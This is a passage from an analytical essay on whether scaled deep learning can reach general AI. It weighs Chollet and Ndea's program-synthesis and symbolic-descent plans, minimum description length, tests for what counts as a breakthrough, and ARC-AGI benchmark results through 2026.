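In October 2024, Chollet concluded that reaching general AI requires merging machine learning with discrete program search, which he said belongs to "an entirely separate branch of computer science." He doubted that either form of abstraction could go very far without the other, so he thought neither scaling the current approach nor program search alone would be enough.

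Ndea, the laboratory he and Knoop launched in January 2025, took this as its founding idea. Its name comes from the Greek words for intuitive understanding and logical reasoning. Ndea says that deep learning's problems are fundamental and that incremental improvements to existing methods will not lead to AGI. It calls program synthesis a new paradigm, about as mature in 2025 as deep learning was around 2012, and describes program synthesis and deep learning as "equally important". It says other laboratories had begun to explore program synthesis but mostly saw it as a small component.

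Chollet expressed much the same view later in 2025. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he expected systems to work somewhat like human programmers, developing a solution for each new problem. His design is close to DreamCoder with a much stronger network. Deep learning proposes candidates while a symbolic search assembles programs from a growing library of parts.

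The moderate claim is therefore that AGI will have two essential halves. Such an AGI could still include a very large neural network, and continued progress in deep learning could still matter a great deal.

### An alternative to deep learning

Chollet described a more radical aim in an interview that Y Combinator, the start-up investor, released on 27 March 2026. Ndea quotes him as saying that the laboratory is trying to build a new branch of machine learning, "An alternative to Deep Learning itself". A chapter title in Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* describes the aim more concretely as replacing neural nets with compact symbolic programs.

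Under this plan, the system would still learn from data, but it would produce a symbolic model instead of a large set of fitted parameters. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the interview, Chollet wants the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. He expects such models to need much less data, run more efficiently and generalise better. Since gradient descent cannot find them, Ndea is developing a replacement called symbolic descent. He also distinguished this work from code generation and coding agents, which add a layer on top of language models, whereas Ndea aims to rebuild the underlying technology.

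The break with deep learning may be less complete than it sounds. In February 2026, a month before the interview, Ndea researcher Céline Hocquette (2026) described the goal as combining logic-based reasoning with guided search in *Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea*, and one of the two jobs she advertised was in deep learning guided search. Y Combinator's *Ndea* still lists merging deep learning with program synthesis as the laboratory's first goal. Even the summary of the March interview mentions deep learning as a guide for the search.

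These statements are compatible if the network helps to find the model but forms no part of it. For example, a network might rank possible programs during learning, after which the system keeps only the winning program. In the terms used earlier, Ndea would be building a learned symbolic model with a neural guide. The change from 2025 would then be in where the learned knowledge ends up. The network, previously an equal part of the system, would now be a search tool that Ndea could in principle replace with another.

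### The shortest description

The principle behind the plan is older than deep learning's success. Jorma Rissanen proposed it in 1978 under the name minimum description length. To explain some data, choose the program that minimises

L(program) + L(data given program)

where L is a length in bits. The first term is the cost of writing down the program. The second is the cost of writing down whatever the program gets wrong or leaves out, so that someone with both parts could reconstruct the data exactly.

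In the grid puzzle where every coloured cell spreads along its row, if the language has 20 operations, specifying each one takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. The two example answers contain 18 cells with ten possible values each, so writing out a cell takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Correcting one wrong cell requires its position and its proper value, which takes 4.2 + 3.3 = 7.5 bits. We also assume that filling every row takes three operations and filling only the top and bottom rows takes four.

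| Explanation | L(program) | L(data given program) | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out both answers | 4.3 | 59.8 | 64.1 |
| Fill only the top and bottom rows | 17.3 | 15.0 | 32.3 |
| Fill every row | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 |

The rule about the top and bottom rows gets two cells wrong in the second example, and correcting them takes 15 bits. With corrections counted, the right rule is much shorter. It would still be chosen if one answer cell were misprinted, because correcting that cell would take 7.5 bits, while adding two operations to make an exception of it would take 8.6. A program that treats every accident in the data as a rule is usually too long to be chosen.

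A short program that reproduces the answers probably captures a real pattern, because there are few short programs. The language has only 8,000 programs of three operations, whereas 18 cells can take 10^18 combinations of values. If the answers were random, the chance that any of those programs reproduced them would be less than one in 10^14.

DreamCoder already uses this principle. Taking logarithms of its formula for choosing programs, P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L), turns the product of two probabilities into the sum of two lengths. The 2019 definition of intelligence also depends on shortest programs, so the radical claim partly originates in Chollet's earlier work.

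But the principle doesn't settle the argument with deep learning. Program lengths depend on the language, and the right rule would be longer in a language with no convenient way to fill a row. With only two small examples, it might even be longer than a program that copies. Somebody has to choose the operations, or the system has to learn them from many other tasks. The principle doesn't require symbolic programs either. "ARC-AGI Without Pretraining", by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, won third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards for a small network that uses gradient descent to find a short description of each puzzle.

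It also doesn't make the search easier. For a general programming language, no procedure can always find the shortest program that produces given data. Programs have no gradient to follow, so symbolic descent would need another way to tell which changes bring a program closer to a good one.

### What Ndea has made public

Chollet has described the purpose of symbolic descent and the property that the models it finds should have, but Ndea has not published an algorithm that others could run. In the first half of 2026, Ndea's public feed carried podcast interviews, job advertisements and news of ARC-AGI-3, but no results from a system of its own. Its Y Combinator profile lists a team of 15, so the lack of results is only weak evidence about whether the idea will work.

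Hocquette's earlier research may hint at Ndea's direction. In "Relational decomposition for program synthesis", posted in August 2024, before Ndea launched, she and Andrew Cropper broke each example into many small facts, such as the colour of one cell, and had the system learn rules connecting the input facts to the output facts. In another paper, she and colleagues applied minimum description length to learning logic programs from data containing errors. Neither paper describes symbolic descent, and Ndea may be doing something quite different.

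The best public test of a similar idea comes from outside the laboratory, in Case and Danger's 2026 paper *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The paper presents AlexNot, which has no neural network. It uses an evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns such as shapes and movement. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, with each task taking 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

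A score of 13% is surprisingly good for a program that costs almost nothing to run, and it supports Chollet's point about efficiency. It is also far below the 85% that Symbolica reported on the same public tasks with a language model. Case and Danger themselves argue for hybrids and against a return to purely symbolic AI.

Ndea's founding statement called its chance of success "low, but not zero", and Summify's summary of the March interview puts it at around 10 to 15%. The summary doesn't make clear what would count as success, so the figure deserves little weight. Chollet's argument for trying anyway is that almost everyone else is working on language models, so one more laboratory doing the same would add little, while an alternative that worked could be worth a great deal. This resembles Christiano's 2016 argument that a probability of just over 10% was enough to justify work on prosaic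 AGI.

### The forecast of January 2025

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and his colleagues also predicted that every frontier AI system would adopt program synthesis, "together with closely related test-time search techniques", within 12 to 24 months. That period began in January 2025 and has three months left.

On a loose reading, the forecast has come true. Reasoning models use extra computation to try and check ideas before they answer, and the leading developers sell agents that write code, run it and revise it. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) called the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one task, the defining theme of 2025. Marcus goes further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* and calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a victory for neurosymbolic AI.

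However, the forecast held up largely because its wording included related search techniques. OpenAI had already released o1 and demonstrated o3 when the report appeared, so it was fairly safe to predict that other companies would follow with something similar. The forecast was still right about how quickly and widely the change would spread.

On a strict reading, program synthesis means an explicit search through a space of programs, and there is little sign that every frontier system has adopted it. In a coding agent, the language model usually supplies nearly all the judgement about what to try. Chollet's own usage in 2026 is stricter still. He says program synthesis as Ndea practises it is not code generation or coding agents, which excludes the most popular evidence for his forecast. Chollet deserves credit for predicting systems that search and check while they work, but his forecast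 gives little support to the idea that AGI needs symbolic programs as an equal partner to neural networks, and none to symbolic descent.

### Which thesis each claim contradicts

According to the moderate claim, language models lack one of the two halves of general intelligence, however far developers scale them. This contradicts the narrow prosaic thesis. Chollet intends the claim to contradict the broad thesis as well, because he regards program search as a separate field and the merger as a new paradigm. Whether it does depends on what counts as an ordinary refinement. Google DeepMind's description of the current paradigm already includes a network joined to a tree search, so someone who accepts that description could count Chollet's hybrid as more deep learning.

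If the radical claim is right and AGI has to come from symbolic models that replace neural networks, both the narrow and the broad thesis are false. But Chollet's reported wording in 2026 was sometimes milder than in 2024, when he said that nobody could reach AGI purely by scaling the current approach. In the March interview, according to the summary, he called that approach not necessarily optimal. A cheaper and more elegant route to AGI could exist even if deep learning got there first, so a bet on symbolic descent contradicts the prosaic theses only if it includes the claim that deep learning will fall short.

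## What the prosaic theses mean by a breakthrough

Anyone who claims that deep learning will or won't reach AGI has to know which changes would still count as deep learning and which would be a breakthrough. The word "prosaic" helps less than it seems to, because people use it for two claims. The first is that known methods suffice, so developers can reach AGI by scaling up and refining what they already have. The second is that AGI needs no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The first claim implies the second, but not the reverse, because a new method can consist entirely of old ideas.

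The two claims are easy to confuse. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* begins with Christiano's condition about new ideas and restates it "in other words" as the claim that present techniques are sufficient if scaled far enough. Christiano's 2016 wording was about new ideas and didn't require a neural network.

Suppose a laboratory builds AGI by combining a neural network that proposes programs with a decades-old kind of program search, and neither part achieves much alone. If only the combination is new, the system is prosaic in Christiano's sense, but anyone who forecast that deep learning would be enough was wrong.

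### Four tests

People call a method a breakthrough for at least four different reasons, and each reason suggests a test.

An idea passes the novelty test if it was missing from published research on a stated date. Without a date the test is useless, because every idea would fail it once published.

The trend test asks whether performance jumped above the line it had been following. It has a precise form in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that was last substantially updated in 2020:

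jump in years = (new value − last value) / usual progress per year − years since the last value

If a measure that usually rises by two units a year has risen from 600 to 800 in the past five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years moderate and one of a hundred years large. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit weight of explosive.

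The learning test is whether a method changes how experience turns into lasting knowledge. A network with a new design still learns by gradient descent. Symbolic descent would replace gradient descent, if Ndea gets it to work.

A method passes the foresight test if an informed forecaster could have written it down beforehand, in enough detail for engineers to start trying it. Christiano had something like this in mind when he said prosaic AGI would turn up no "unknown unknowns". He guessed that someone forced in 1990 to describe a concrete way AGI might work could have given a 10 to 20% probability to the methods he called prosaic in 2016. So foresight comes in degrees. It also depends on how detailed the prediction has to be, since anybody can predict "a better network".

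The tests give different results even on famous cases. AlexNet's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, but according to AI Impacts, its improvement in error rate amounted to less than ten years of progress at the previous rate. That rate was based on only two years of contest results. The ratings of the best chess programs also showed no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

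### The transformer

Before 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so a detail from the first page has to last through thousands of updates. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares each token directly with all the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their information. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits modern chips.

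Judged from 2016, the transformer narrowly passes the novelty test. Translation systems had used attention since 2014 as an addition to a recurrent network, and the new idea was to drop the recurrence. Christiano would presumably have considered this a detail, since he expected builders to find out which architecture works. The transformer fails the learning test because it learns by the same gradient descent on the same prediction task as its predecessors. On foresight, many people in 2016 expected better designs, but probably few would have described this one.

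The trend test gives a less stable answer. Researchers often measure an improvement by the computation it saves: a gain of 7 means that the new method needs a seventh of the computation to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a gain of about 7 for the transformer. All algorithmic improvements over nine years came to about 20,000, so on a logarithmic scale the transformer's share is

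log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20%

or nearly two years of ordinary progress. At that rate, a jump of ten years would take a gain of about 60,000. No single method in AI is likely to pass AI Impacts' threshold on this measure, so the size of a jump in years is more informative here than a pass or a fail.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the transformer has no single gain. They trained LSTMs and modern transformers of many sizes and compared how fast the error fell as computation C increased. If the avoidable part of the error falls as C^(−α) for the LSTM and as C^(−β) for the transformer, with β larger than α, the gain grows in proportion to

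C^(1 − α/β)

The transformer's advantage therefore grows as developers use more computation. It was 7.9 at an easy level of performance and 29 at a harder one, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77 for the amounts of computation in use in 2017. At the same rate of progress as before, a gain of 77 equals about four years of progress. These estimates are far from settled, since Gundlach and colleagues also attribute a gain of 60 to the paper that gives 7. Later refinements to the transformer, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding position, gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

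They estimate that the move to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of data account for 88% of the efficiency gained by 2023, measured logarithmically. The largest network they trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. If they are roughly right, it makes little sense to ask whether the new idea or the scaling deserves the credit, because the idea helped modestly on small computing budgets and much more on budgets that nobody had when it appeared.

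### Learning from human feedback

A language model fresh from pre-training continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give answers that people like. People first compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second network to give each answer a score r, such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

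If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Researchers had trained small systems on human ratings well before 2016, so RLHF fails the novelty test from that date. It also fails the foresight test, because a well-informed person could have outlined the version for deep networks when Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI". He and his colleagues published that version seven months later, in June 2017, and tried it on video games and simulated robots.

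RLHF's result on the trend test depends on what one measures. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That is a large gain in usefulness, but RLHF did not make the small model better than GPT-3 at predicting text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts RLHF, along with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, among the changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". One can dispute this, since a small model that does the work of a large one saves compute, but the saving varies so widely from task to task that a single figure would mean little.

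The learning test is hardest to apply here. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights, but the model now learns from judgements of its own output instead of by copying text. Someone who counts the source of the signal as part of the principle of learning could call this a change of principle for language models. It wasn't a new principle for AI as a whole even in 2016, when Christiano already expected prosaic AGI to learn mainly by reinforcement.

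### Reasoning models

Training a reasoning model replaces the human judgement with a check. In a common version, the model writes, say, eight chains of thought for a mathematics problem whose answer is known. If two reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful chain scores 0.75 above the average and each failed one 0.25 below it. Gradient descent makes the tokens of the successful chains more likely, and those of the failed chains less likely, in proportion to these differences.

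Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from reasoning training. It fits a curve relating pre-training computation to benchmark scores, then uses the curve to estimate how much computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its probable successor with reasoning training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates across several models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10, while the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more computation to train. At the rate used for the transformer, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress.

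These models save on training but think for longer before answering. With extended thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes about half of the model's gain to these extra tokens and half to the training. The method assumes that each reasoning model was built from a particular older model, which the developers have mostly not confirmed. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and very little on creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken, though only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement.

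Epoch AI adds that the gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is doubtful if the transformer's gain was already 77 in 2017, but that figure is based on errors in predicting text, whereas the gain Epoch AI describes is based on test scores.

There is also evidence of a lasting change of pace. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on its index of benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Progress in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both are changes in the slope of a trend, which AI Impacts records separately from jumps. After the printing press, for example, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. OpenAI released o1 in September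 2024, five months after growth in the index sped up, so something else must have started the acceleration unless the April date is imprecise.

Judged from January 2024, reasoning training fails the other three tests. In 2022 researchers had already trained a language model on its own chains of thought that led to right answers, a method called STaR. By then, people writing about AI risk treated a large pre-trained network, further trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, as a standard picture of how AGI might come about. In reasoning training, the model also still learns by gradient descent.

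| Test | Transformer, judged from 2016 | RLHF, judged from 2016 | Reasoning training, judged from January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New idea | Yes, as a network design | No | No |
| Jump off the trend | Two to four years of progress, more at larger scale | Very large in what people prefer, with no agreed measure overall | About two years on some benchmarks, nothing on a few |
| New principle of learning | No | No, but a new signal for language models | No |
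| Beyond an informed forecast | Mostly yes | No | No |

The transformer does best on novelty and foresight, while reasoning models could count as a breakthrough only on the trend test. People who agree on every fact in the table can therefore disagree about which was the breakthrough.

### New paradigm or more of the same

Opinion divided along these lines when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI named its model o1 instead of continuing the numbered GPT series. Knoop placed o1 in the old paradigm, while Chollet credited o3 with adapting to novelty. In early 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could answer with or without extended thinking. In the passage Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic called the model without extended thinking an "upgraded version" of its predecessor. That wording suggests continuity, but it describes the mode in which the model reasons least.

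Almost a year after o1, Epoch AI itself called reasoning training a major algorithmic innovation and "more of a general paradigm shift" than earlier improvements made after pre-training. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also describes it as the main one of the few recent algorithmic changes with a massive impact. But it adds that reasoning training depends vitally on the right datasets, and that better data had far more effect than most other algorithmic changes. Better data is a very prosaic kind of improvement. The paper's claims are one practitioner's judgement, based on experience in the field and not on measurement.

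Reasoning models were therefore a breakthrough in performance on checkable problems such as mathematics and programming. The prosaic theses allow this kind of breakthrough, because reasoning models combined a language model with reinforcement learning, and both were already in wide use. Their success is evidence against the stricter forecast that pre-training on ever more text would be enough by itself, but not against the narrow thesis as defined here, which also allows further training.

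### How a thesis absorbs its exceptions

That last sentence should make a critic suspicious. Anyone who defines the narrow thesis after 2024 will include further training, because everyone now knows that it works. If AGI turns out to need some other addition, a defender can call that a refinement of deep learning too, so the thesis can never be proved wrong. Critics can make the opposite mistake by calling every useful change a breakthrough. They can then count the transformer, RLHF and reasoning training as three refutations of the prosaic view, and no result could ever confirm it. Chollet's forecast favored program synthesis instead, but its clause about related search techniques made it similarly hard to prove wrong.

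Both moves are easy to make in hindsight. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes the techniques behind o3 as an implementation of the proverbial advice to "think before you speak". This description makes them sound predictable, but an engineer couldn't work out from the proverb which tokens to reward.

The same paper discusses a similar complaint about tests of intelligence, that whenever a machine passes one, people decide the test was inadequate and invent a harder one. It offers a kinder explanation, that the tests change because people come to understand intelligence better. The definition of "prosaic" may have changed for a similar reason, if researchers learned from o1 that the methods of 2022 had more potential than they had realised. That would be a good reason to revise the definition, but a definition revised after o1 can't count as having predicted it.

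The loss can be put in terms of probability. A result changes the odds on a thesis by the factor

P(result if the thesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose proponents of the prosaic view had put the chance that reinforcement learning on language models would soon master contest mathematics at 60%, and their rivals had put it at 20%. The success would then have tripled the odds in favour of the prosaic view. If both sides would have counted either outcome as support for their own view, the result leaves the odds unchanged.

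### Ingredient lists with dates

The remedy is to choose a date and write down in advance what a prosaic system may contain. The list must also specify whether an idea qualifies once it is published or only after it has worked at scale, and whether builders may combine the ingredients in new ways. A forecast about deep learning must also require that gradient descent does the learning.

Amodei's 2017 hypothesis, with its date and short list of what matters, comes fairly close. But one item on the list, an objective that keeps giving useful signal as training grows, fits text prediction and reinforcement learning equally well, so no one could have used it to choose between them.

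When Christiano published his definition in November 2016, the list would have included deep networks built from convolution, recurrence or attention, along with gradient descent, text prediction and reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's victory that March would have added tree search guided by a network. If new arrangements of these parts are allowed, as they were on Christiano's terms, a present-day reasoning model contains nothing else of importance. If they are not, the transformer is excluded and language models have to be LSTMs. The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that developers would then have needed about 77 times as much computation at the scale of 2017, and more than 350 times as much at the scale of 2023. The strict list might still lead to AGI in principle, but it failed within a few years as a forecast of what people would build.

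In **mid-2020**, OpenAI had just described GPT-3, so the list includes the transformer, pre-training on web text and learning from human comparisons. Two sensible people could have written different lists. One, impressed by GPT-3, might have allowed only larger networks and more text, which excludes reasoning models because they depend on reinforcement learning. The other might have allowed reinforcement learning on anything the model writes, which covers a chain of thought even if that person never imagined one. DreamCoder's method, from the same year, belongs on a list of published ideas, but it breaks the condition about gradient descent because a separate procedure builds its library of code.

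If publication is enough to qualify, a list of known ingredients drawn up in January 2024 would include step-by-step reasoning, tools that run code, and training on successful chains of thought. Reasoning models would then fit the list completely. If an ingredient must first have worked at scale, reasoning models would not fit, because o1 was still eight months away, though they would fit a list drawn up a year later. Symbolic descent is excluded under either rule because Ndea did not exist yet. If AGI came from symbolic descent, the January 2024 list would have failed, and adding symbolic descent afterwards would not change that.

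## What raised scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet's benchmarks are the longest public record of hybrids and plain networks attempting the same problems. The best score rose from 20% in 2020 to nearly 100% in 2026, although Chollet's team released two harder versions during that time. A high score may come from the network's parameters, from a search through many candidate answers, or from the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools, prompts and repeated attempts, and the score alone doesn't show which. The best evidence comes from the few cases in which someone changed one of these and left the others mostly the same.

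### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

A score also depends on which puzzles the system had to solve. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles: 400 easy ones for training, 400 harder ones for public evaluation, 100 semi-private and 100 private. The public puzzles and their answers are online, so a model may have trained on them. The organisers keep the private puzzles to themselves, and contest entries must run without internet access.

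Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so anyone who tests one has to send it the puzzles. Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the organisers created the semi-private set for these tests, to keep the private puzzles away from companies that might train on them. The private set still becomes less reliable with use, because every score reveals a little about the answers. By the end of 2024, contestants had received about 10,000 scores on its 100 puzzles, according to Chollet and colleagues.

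Scores can differ widely between the puzzle sets. One 2024 entry, which used test-time training, scored 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues treat any gap above ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the solver does better on puzzles its developers could see than on new ones.

### From brute force to fine-tuning

The program that won the first contest, in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. It used no learning and scored 20% on the private set. No deep learning entry scored above 1% that year, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles.

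But brute force could solve more than 20% of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues later found that 49% of the private puzzles had each been solved by at least one 2020 team, and all these teams used some kind of brute-force search. A method that nobody considers intelligent could therefore solve about half of the benchmark, and part of every later score on ARC-AGI-1 comes from that half.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on the semi-private set by having GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle. The same model scored 5% when asked once for the answer grid. So the other 38 points came from sampling many programs, running and repairing them, and prompting carefully. GPT-4o still limited the score, because more sampling doesn't help if the model never writes the right program.

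Test-time training did better still in the 2024 contest. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but didn't publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. Test-time training relies on gradient descent, so it is usually counted as deep learning. But the ARChitects' system also included an explicit search. They describe combining an eight-billion-parameter language model with a depth-first search through its possible outputs and a separate procedure for choosing among the results.

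In a depth-first search of this kind, the network writes the answer grid one token at a time and assigns a probability to each option for the next token. The software follows every option whose running product of probabilities stays above a threshold, say 10%, and backtracks when the product falls below it. The probabilities of all complete grids add up to 1, so at most ten grids can survive, and the search finds every one of them. Random sampling might produce the most likely grid five times and miss the second most likely.

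To choose among the surviving candidates, the software runs the network on rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of the puzzle and multiplies the probabilities the network assigns to each candidate across the versions. Suppose candidate A gets 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 in three versions, and candidate B gets 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A has the higher probability in the first version, but its product is 0.012 and B's is 0.036, so the system answers with B. The system never writes a program for the puzzle. It is a network with a symbolic search over its outputs, so it is close to guided search.

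### Search and fine-tuning on equal terms

Contest scores can't show whether test-time training teaches a network something new or brings out what it had already learned. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tested this with his own simple puzzles, controlling exactly what each system had seen. Fourteen training tasks used operations such as flipping a grid, shifting it by one cell and painting its coloured cells green, alone or in pairs. Seven test tasks needed the same operations in new combinations, such as flipping the grid horizontally, shifting it to the right and then flipping it vertically.

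His own system, GridCoder 2, is a guided search in which a small transformer proposes one instruction at a time. The software runs each instruction and feeds the resulting grid back to the transformer, which then proposes the next. If the task is to flip and then shift, the transformer receives the flipped grid before it proposes the shift. A queue holds all the unfinished programs in order of probability, so the software can return to another one when the current one isn't leading to a solution. Every system had three minutes per puzzle.

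| System | Solved on the seven new tasks |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| The same network without search | 10% |
| An earlier GridCoder, which searches without seeing intermediate grids | 43% |
| Fine-tuning on each puzzle, starting from an untrained language model | 10% |
| An open-source version of AlphaEvolve with GPT-4.1 mini | 14% |

The first two rows give one of the best-controlled comparisons in the field because both use the same network. It solves 10% of the puzzles with its first guesses and 80% when software searches through its other guesses. The gap between the two GridCoders is harder to interpret because they also use different programming languages.

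The fourth row shows a reduced version of the fine-tuning system that came second in the 2024 contest. Ouellette started it from random parameters instead of those of a trained language model, and he removed its ability to rotate or flip whole tasks to make new ones. When he undid both changes, it solved 90%, more than GridCoder 2. With both undone but no fine-tuning on the individual puzzle, it solved 50%.

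Ouellette concludes that test-time training mostly elicits knowledge from pre-training and does not teach the network new combinations. His best evidence is a task in which every cell moves one place to the left. The training set contained right shifts but no left shifts. Flipping both grids of a right-shift example turns it into a left-shift example, so when such flips were allowed, the system in effect practised the test task, and it solved it easily.

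This explains the 90% well, but it is less damaging to deep learning than it may seem, because a person would also use the knowledge that a rule still holds in a mirror. GridCoder 2 also had help, since Ouellette wrote the 34 basic operations in its language. Relying on hand-written operations becomes a handicap on real puzzles. With 45 operations, GridCoder 2 could in principle solve only 18 of the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, mainly because its language had no way to pick out objects. It solved 15 of them, or 1.5% of the whole training set. Explicit search was therefore much better at combining known operations, but the pretrained network had far more operations to combine.

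### What o3 was doing

In December 2024, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. No earlier system had come near these scores. OpenAI had trained the model on about three quarters of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but the results don't show how well the model would have done with no prior exposure to the benchmark.

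Chollet read o3's score as support for program search. He suggested that the model searched through possible chains of thought, each describing the steps of a solution, while a second model judged which to pursue. He compared this to AlphaZero's tree search. On this view, a chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, and o3 was a hybrid that used words instead of code. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, so he presented this as a guess.

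Some facts fit this guess. o3 wrote tens of thousands of tokens on each attempt, and it scored higher when given more attempts. GPT-4o, which answered immediately, had scored 5%. Something that happened while o3 was answering made a very large difference.

Other evidence also counts against a tree search. OpenAI's own researchers described o3 as a language model trained with more reinforcement learning than o1. The token counts that ARC Prize published work out to about 55,000 per attempt in both the 6-attempt and 1,024-attempt runs. If the larger budget had gone into a deeper search, each attempt would probably have been longer. The similar lengths suggest that o3 instead made many separate attempts, followed by a choice among the answers. Going from 6 to 1,024 attempts raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each of the 7.4 doublings. If the same rate held below six attempts,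 a single attempt would have scored around 71%, and most of the result would have come from the trained model and one chain of thought.

Later models make an outer search look unnecessary. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its openly downloadable parameters are for a network that writes tokens in order, with no search program attached. This result came a year and a half after o3's, on an old benchmark with many similar puzzles available for training, so it can't settle what o3 did. It does show that a reasoning model can outscore o3 without tree search.

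o3 probably used internal search, together with repeated sampling at the higher budget. Whether that confirms Chollet's reading depends on whether a chain of thought that tries and checks ideas counts as search, which is disputed, as described earlier. If he meant the specific mechanism, with a separate judge and a tree, the public evidence is mostly against him.

### Two rules in one puzzle

Chollet's team built ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, to resist the older methods. Case and Danger explain that the designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, and that most puzzles now combine two or more rules. Scores fell sharply, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released that April got less than 3%.

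| Date | System | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of the contest | 24% | Private |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's harness with several methods | 72.9% | Semi-private |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Semi-private |

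NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter network for these puzzles and won with a score of 24%. The contest set tight limits on computation, so this score is not directly comparable with those of commercial systems.

AlexNot, the program search from Case and Danger's paper, uses no neural network, so it gives a rough measure of what a symbolic solver adds to one. It got through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which left nearly all the allowed time for NVARC's system. Together they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, where NVARC had scored 24.03%. If the two scores are on the same puzzles, AlexNot added 7.5 points, or about nine puzzles in 120. On the public set, it solved 13.33%, or 16 puzzles in 120. If the hidden puzzles are also about as hard for AlexNot as the public ones, NVARC's network would fail on more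 than half of the puzzles AlexNot can solve.

That is a better argument for hybrids than AlexNot's own score. The two kinds of solver fail on different puzzles, as Chollet and colleagues had noticed on ARC-AGI-1. Any second solver with different weaknesses would also have helped, but few would have cost only a fraction of a cent.

Among the commercial systems, Poetiq's result is the most informative because we also know that its underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 31% on its own. Poetiq, a small company, built software that has the model propose a solution, checks it against the examples and prompts the model to improve it. This raised the score by about 23 points and the price to $30 per puzzle. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model without such software at the time, at $2.20 per puzzle.

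Johan Land, working alone, went further by combining many approaches on top of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. His record lasted a few days, and Google's Deep Think passed it the same month with a score of 84.6%. Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that follows several lines of thought in parallel. Google hasn't published how it generates or selects them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the score comes from the network and how much from a search that Google has moved inside the product. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. On this benchmark, an outside harness raised scores substantially, but the next generation of models overtook those scores within months.

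This could mean that the network matters more than the harness, or that developers noticed which loops of trying and checking worked and trained their models to perform them. The scores are consistent with both readings.

### Games without instructions

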